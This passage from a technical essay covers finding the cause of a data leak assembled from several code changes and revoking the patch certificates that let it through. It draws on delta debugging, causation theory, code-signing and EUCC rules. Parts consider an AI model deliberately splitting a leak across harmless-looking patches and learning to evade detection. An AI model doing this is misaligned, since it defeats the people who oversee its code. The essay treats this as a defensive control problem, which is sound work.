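A more direct method is to rebuild the system without a change and see whether it still leaks. Zeller, one of the inventors of SZZ, automated this approach under the name delta debugging. His program builds versions with different combinations of changes and narrows them down to a minimal set that causes the failure. When a new release of the debugger GDB stopped working properly for some users, the program found the one responsible change among 178,000 changed lines within a few hours, as he reports in *Yesterday, My Program Worked. Today, It Does Not. Why?*

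This gets difficult if a fifth change, E, arrives just before D. E updates the networking library that `send` uses. For reliability, the new version sends every message twice, once directly and once through an internal company relay that forwards messages to outside addresses. The service already has permission to contact the relay. E is harmless when it arrives because no running code sends an unredacted record.

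The service now leaks under this condition:

A ∧ C ∧ D ∧ (B ∨ E)

The certifier rebuilds the service in a test environment, using invented customer records and the settings and permissions in force when the leak happened. The certifier then removes one change at a time.

| Removed | Does the service still leak? |
|---|---|
| A | no |
| B | yes, through the relay |
| C | no |
| D | no |
| E | yes, directly |
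| B and E together | no |

If the certifier removed only one change at a time, it would wrongly conclude that neither network change mattered. The record needs only one route out, and each change supplies one.

The certifier can avoid this mistake by looking for minimal sufficient sets. A set of changes is sufficient if adding those changes to P₀ causes the leak, and minimal if no smaller part of it does. Here there are two:

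{A, B, C, D} and {A, C, D, E}

A search that stops at the first minimal set will miss either B or E. To find the other minimal sets, the certifier can search again with each member of the first set removed in turn. Removing B leads to the second set. With five changes, the certifier could try all 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but with 30 changes there are more than a billion.

Some combinations of changes don't build because later changes can rely on earlier ones, a problem described in Saarland University's lecture slides on delta debugging. Change C calls the helper from A, so the program may not compile without A. The certifier can replace the helper with a harmless substitute, such as a function that does nothing. It should record which substitute it used, since the test compares the real helper with that particular replacement.

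### Causes that were not necessary

Lawyers call the single-removal test the but-for test, as in "the leak would not have happened but for change A." The test fails for B and E because of overdetermination. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), this term usually refers to causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of causation that deals with such cases. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the example of a forest that burns down after lightning strikes a tree and an arsonist drops a match. Each event passes the but-for test if the fire needed both, but neither passes alone if either would have been enough.

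In Halpern's modified definition, a set of events X caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. If X had been different, and some chosen set of other facts had stayed as they actually were, the outcome would not have happened.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

For the leak, A, C and D are each causes. B and E are a cause only together, so each is "part of a cause". Under the original version of the definition, B and E are each causes. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) explains a rival approach that also counts each of them as a cause, because it defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. B is a necessary element of {A, B, C, D}, and E is a necessary element of {A, C, D, E}.

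Keeping B and E, the two network changes, on the list matters more than how they are labelled. Higo and colleagues' benchmark counts only commits that were necessary for the failure, so a perfect score on this leak would require naming A, C and D and omitting B and E. If the company then repaired only the helper, the service would still have two open routes for the next function that fails to redact.

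The answer can also depend on details that appear only in a log. Suppose the library used the relay only when a direct connection failed. With B in place, the direct connection worked, so the relay never carried a record. In a similar example from Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. His definition lets the certifier hold fixed the fact that the relay carried nothing. If B had been absent and the relay had stayed idle, no record would have left, so B is a cause and E is not. E still needs attention, because it would have caused the same leak without B.

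Tracing the cause of a leak doesn't establish what anyone intended. If a forest fire needed both lightning and an arsonist's match, both are equally causes, but only the arsonist had a motive. Similarly, whoever wrote change A caused the leak, intentionally or not. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as whether one producer wrote all the parts, whether its stated reasons match the code, and what it had read before writing each patch.

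The certifier's own approvals of A, C and D also pass the but-for test. Somebody else should therefore check its account of the cause.

### Three ways a certificate can let a leak through

Revocation is the withdrawal of a certificate after it was issued. Before revoking anything, the certifier should find out what was wrong with each certificate, because the right response differs. Suppose it issued these for the five changes:

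| Certificate | Condition after the leak | Response |
|---|---|---|
| E: the library update adds no outbound route | false from the start | revoke it from the date of issue |
| A, B and C: the change is harmless while the flag is off | true, but no longer applies once the flag is on | treat it as lapsed from the moment D took effect |
| D: the configuration file is well formed and the flag exists | still true, but too narrow to justify turning the flag on | keep it as a record, and require a wider certificate for such changes |

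A false certificate casts doubt on whatever produced it. If a tool missed the relay in E, it may have missed routes in other updates, so the certifier should repair the tool and rerun it on every update it has passed.

A lapsed certificate doesn't show that its issuer made a mistake. The service was safe before D, so nobody needs to search earlier logs for this leak. The fault lies in the process that let the flag change without checking the change against the assumptions listed on the certificates.

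Revoking a narrow certificate would be misleading because its claim is correct. The mistake was accepting it as grounds for turning on the flag. The certifier has to find every other activation it approved on equally narrow grounds, whoever requested it.

The certifier should also suspend every certificate that relies, directly or indirectly, on the faulty one, then recheck each, since some will have enough other evidence to remain valid. When a certificate has lapsed, the certifier needs to suspend and recheck only conclusions about the system after the lapse. When a certificate is narrow, the certifier looks for conclusions that go beyond what it established.

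A chain of whole-codebase certificates can be repaired without redoing every proof. Suppose the certificate for version 10 was false and the company now runs version 15. The later certificates may all still be true, but they no longer establish that version 15 is safe. One new proof for version 15 restores the chain. The certifier needs to examine versions 10 to 14 only to find out whether they leaked.

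### Violation entries in cargo vet

Mozilla's cargo vet records bad versions in violation entries, each of which marks a range of a package's versions as failing a given criterion. The tool then rejects those versions even if they are on the project's list of exemptions. If the company's networking library were on that list, one entry for the versions with the relay would make the next check fail.

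The order of precedence is right, since evidence of a fault should outweigh an earlier decision not to check. But a violation entry applies to package versions and has no field for settings, so it can't record "safe only while the export flag is off". The reason for the entry goes in an optional note, but a patch certifier would need a required field for whether the earlier certificate was false, lapsed or too narrow.

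### Revocation dates in code signing

The best measurements of how revocation works in practice come from code signing. A software publisher gets a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that checks the publisher's identity, and signs programs with the matching private key. Windows checks the signature when a user installs the software. These certificates identify the publisher and prove nothing about the code's behaviour, but revoking them is similar to revoking a patch's certificate.

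A signature can carry a trusted timestamp, which keeps it valid after the certificate expires. Revocation therefore needs an effective date, and only signatures made before it stay valid. Kotzias, Matic and colleagues (2015) found that malware signed before that date still passed the signature check after revocation. They proposed "hard" revocation, which invalidates everything signed with the certificate.

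The right revocation date depends on whether the certificate was false from the start or became unsafe later. If a criminal obtained it under a fake identity, it was always false and needs hard revocation. If a thief stole an honest publisher's key, the certificate was sound until the theft. *Code Signing*, an article on security.com, explains that the date of a theft is hard to establish. A date set too late leaves malware trusted, while one set too early breaks the publisher's genuine software. The article also reports an average delay of 171 days between discovery and revocation.

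In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 11,797 certificates used to sign malware, all issued by public authorities. The authorities had revoked only 17.56% of them. For 1,354 revoked certificates, the researchers could compare the effective date of revocation with the timestamps on known malware. The date was too late for 23.78% of these, which left 2,792 malicious files with valid signatures. *The Broken Shield* (2018) had put the share of improperly revoked certificates at 5%, but for a different sample.

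Many of the remaining certificates can no longer be revoked. An authority signs its revocation lists with its own key, and it may have to destroy that key when the key's certificate expires, which leaves it unable to sign new lists. Zhao and colleagues found that 3,789 of 9,725 abused but unrevoked certificates met the conditions for this problem, and they call these ghost certificates. A patch certifier should make sure it can revoke an approval for as long as the approved code might be in use, even after replacing its own keys.

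Revocation also has no effect unless something checks for it. If the certifier revokes the certificate for E but the service keeps running, records continue to leave through the relay. The system that releases code and settings has to treat a revocation as an activation event and either return to a certified fallback or stop the affected feature.

### Withdrawal under the EUCC scheme

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets the rules for the EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. The holder of a certificate must analyse any potential vulnerability in the product. If the vulnerability is serious enough to affect the certificate and nobody can fix it, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. If a fix is possible, the holder proposes one and the body reviews the certificate.

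After a review, the body may confirm the certificate, withdraw it, or replace it with one that has a different scope. Replacement suits a certificate that was true but too narrow. The European Commission's amendment of December 2025 requires certification reports to state the settings used in testing and the assumptions about the product's environment. This information helps the body decide whether a certificate was false or its assumptions have failed.

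The body can suspend a certificate while it waits for a repair, normally for up to 42 days and never for more than a year in total. The holder must tell buyers, but the suspension "shall not affect the validity of the certificate". This rule protects a manufacturer from losing its market over a problem it may fix in a week. A patch certifier dealing with an untrusted producer should be stricter and refuse to base any new approval on a suspended certificate.

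Two other EUCC rules would work well for patch certification. If a certification body or testing laboratory breaks its obligations, the national authority has to identify the certificates that may be affected, and the certification body then decides whether to keep or withdraw each one. This is the right procedure after a false certificate. Under the second rule, when a certified product is built on another certified product, the holder of the underlying certificate must warn the holders of dependent certificates about a potential vulnerability. An AI producer might not send that warning, so a patch certifier should keep the list of dependent certificates and send the warnings itself.

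### Reopening a producer's other patches

After a leak, the certifier should begin by examining every certificate that shares the weakness that let the leak through, such as all approvals based on the tool that missed the relay, because an unsound certificate is dangerous even if the code's author is honest. The company will also want to know whether the same producer has left anything else in the codebase.

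The producer still matters when deciding where to look next. A hostile producer that knew about a gap in certification would probably have used it more than once. Patches from one AI model have more in common than patches from different employees of one firm, because every copy of a model version has the same weights. Evidence that one copy deliberately assembled a leak is a reason to recheck the work of all copies, including those that other teams use.

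How far back to go depends on what the certifier has found:

| Finding | Reopen certificates from |
|---|---|
| A tool gave false results | the date on which the tool acquired the fault |
| An assumption failed | the date on which it failed |
| Certificates were too narrow | the date on which the certifier began accepting them |
| A model acted deliberately | the first patch by that model version, and earlier versions if they may share the cause |

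The date of the earliest known leak is a poor cutoff for revocation because preparation may have begun much earlier. In the running example, change A arrived months before the leak. Code-signing authorities hesitate to choose an early date because doing so may break legitimate software. A patch certifier can go back further because it can recheck a legitimate patch and renew its certificate without removing the code.

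Rereading every patch is seldom the best way to do this. To protect customers from now on, the certifier needs to check the current codebase with its current settings and permissions, and can ignore patches whose code has since been removed. To find out what has already leaked, it has to reconstruct old versions with their old settings. The EUCC rules help with such investigations by requiring certificate holders to keep a specimen of the product and their certification records for at least five years after the certificate is withdrawn.

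If a full recheck is too expensive, sampling can help only with common problems. The EUCC scheme has national authorities check at least 4% of certificates each year. For the invented team that submits 890 pull requests a month, six months of work comes to 5,340, and 4% of that is about 214. If a fraction f of the patches contain a setup change for another leak, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is about

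(1 − f)ⁿ

For f = 1% and n = 214, the chance of missing every such patch is about 12%. For f = 0.1%, or about five such patches, the chance is about 81%. A certifier looking for a few deliberate changes should instead start with dormant code, new permissions and functions that handle private data.

### Deterrence and innocent contributors

Revocation might also discourage producers from trying again. For a firm that weighs costs and benefits, a sanction deters if

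p × s > g

where p is the probability of detection and punishment, s is the cost of the sanction and g is the expected gain. Code signing shows what happens when the left side is small. A one-year certificate from DigiCert, one of the large authorities, costs $539, and authorities have revoked fewer than a fifth of those that signed malware. Zhao and colleagues found that 84.22% of the abused certificates obtained with false or stolen identities were one-year certificates, compared with 29.25% of those used for benign software. They suggest that abusers choose the short term because they expect to lose the certificate. Revocation is then merely a business expense.

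Abusers also come back under new names. After the certificate authority Sectigo revoked an attacker's first two certificates, the attacker obtained 16 more from it under fake identities. Others changed "LLC" to its Russian equivalent in their company names, or replaced a capital "I" with a lowercase "l". A company could just as easily give a banned model a new account or product name. The certifier should therefore penalize the company that operates the model and require it to declare which model version wrote each patch.

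Sanctions can deter a firm because its managers stand to lose money and contracts. Retraining or replacing a model may prevent further leaks even if the model never anticipated it, but it works as a deterrent only if the model anticipates it and is disposed to avoid it. The certifier can't reliably establish either condition. Training the model on detected leaks could also teach it to evade detection instead of avoiding leaks. Withdrawing the model's permission to submit patches is more reliable, because it limits what the model can do whether or not the model can be deterred.

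The risk to innocent contributors is considerable. Zhao and colleagues found that 77.78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign benign software after the theft, so hard revocation would have hurt many publishers whose only fault was losing a key. In the running example, a rule that punished everyone whose patch contributed would punish the engineer who planned a database transfer and whoever updated the networking library. It would also give developers a reason to hide mistakes that the certifier needs them to report quickly.

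The certifier can reduce this harm by separating rechecks from punishment. Any patch that contributed to the leak should lose its certificate until the certifier rechecks it, with no suggestion that its author did wrong. A ban or a fine should require separate evidence of negligence or intent. The author of change E might then have to wait a few days for a new certificate but would keep the right to submit patches.
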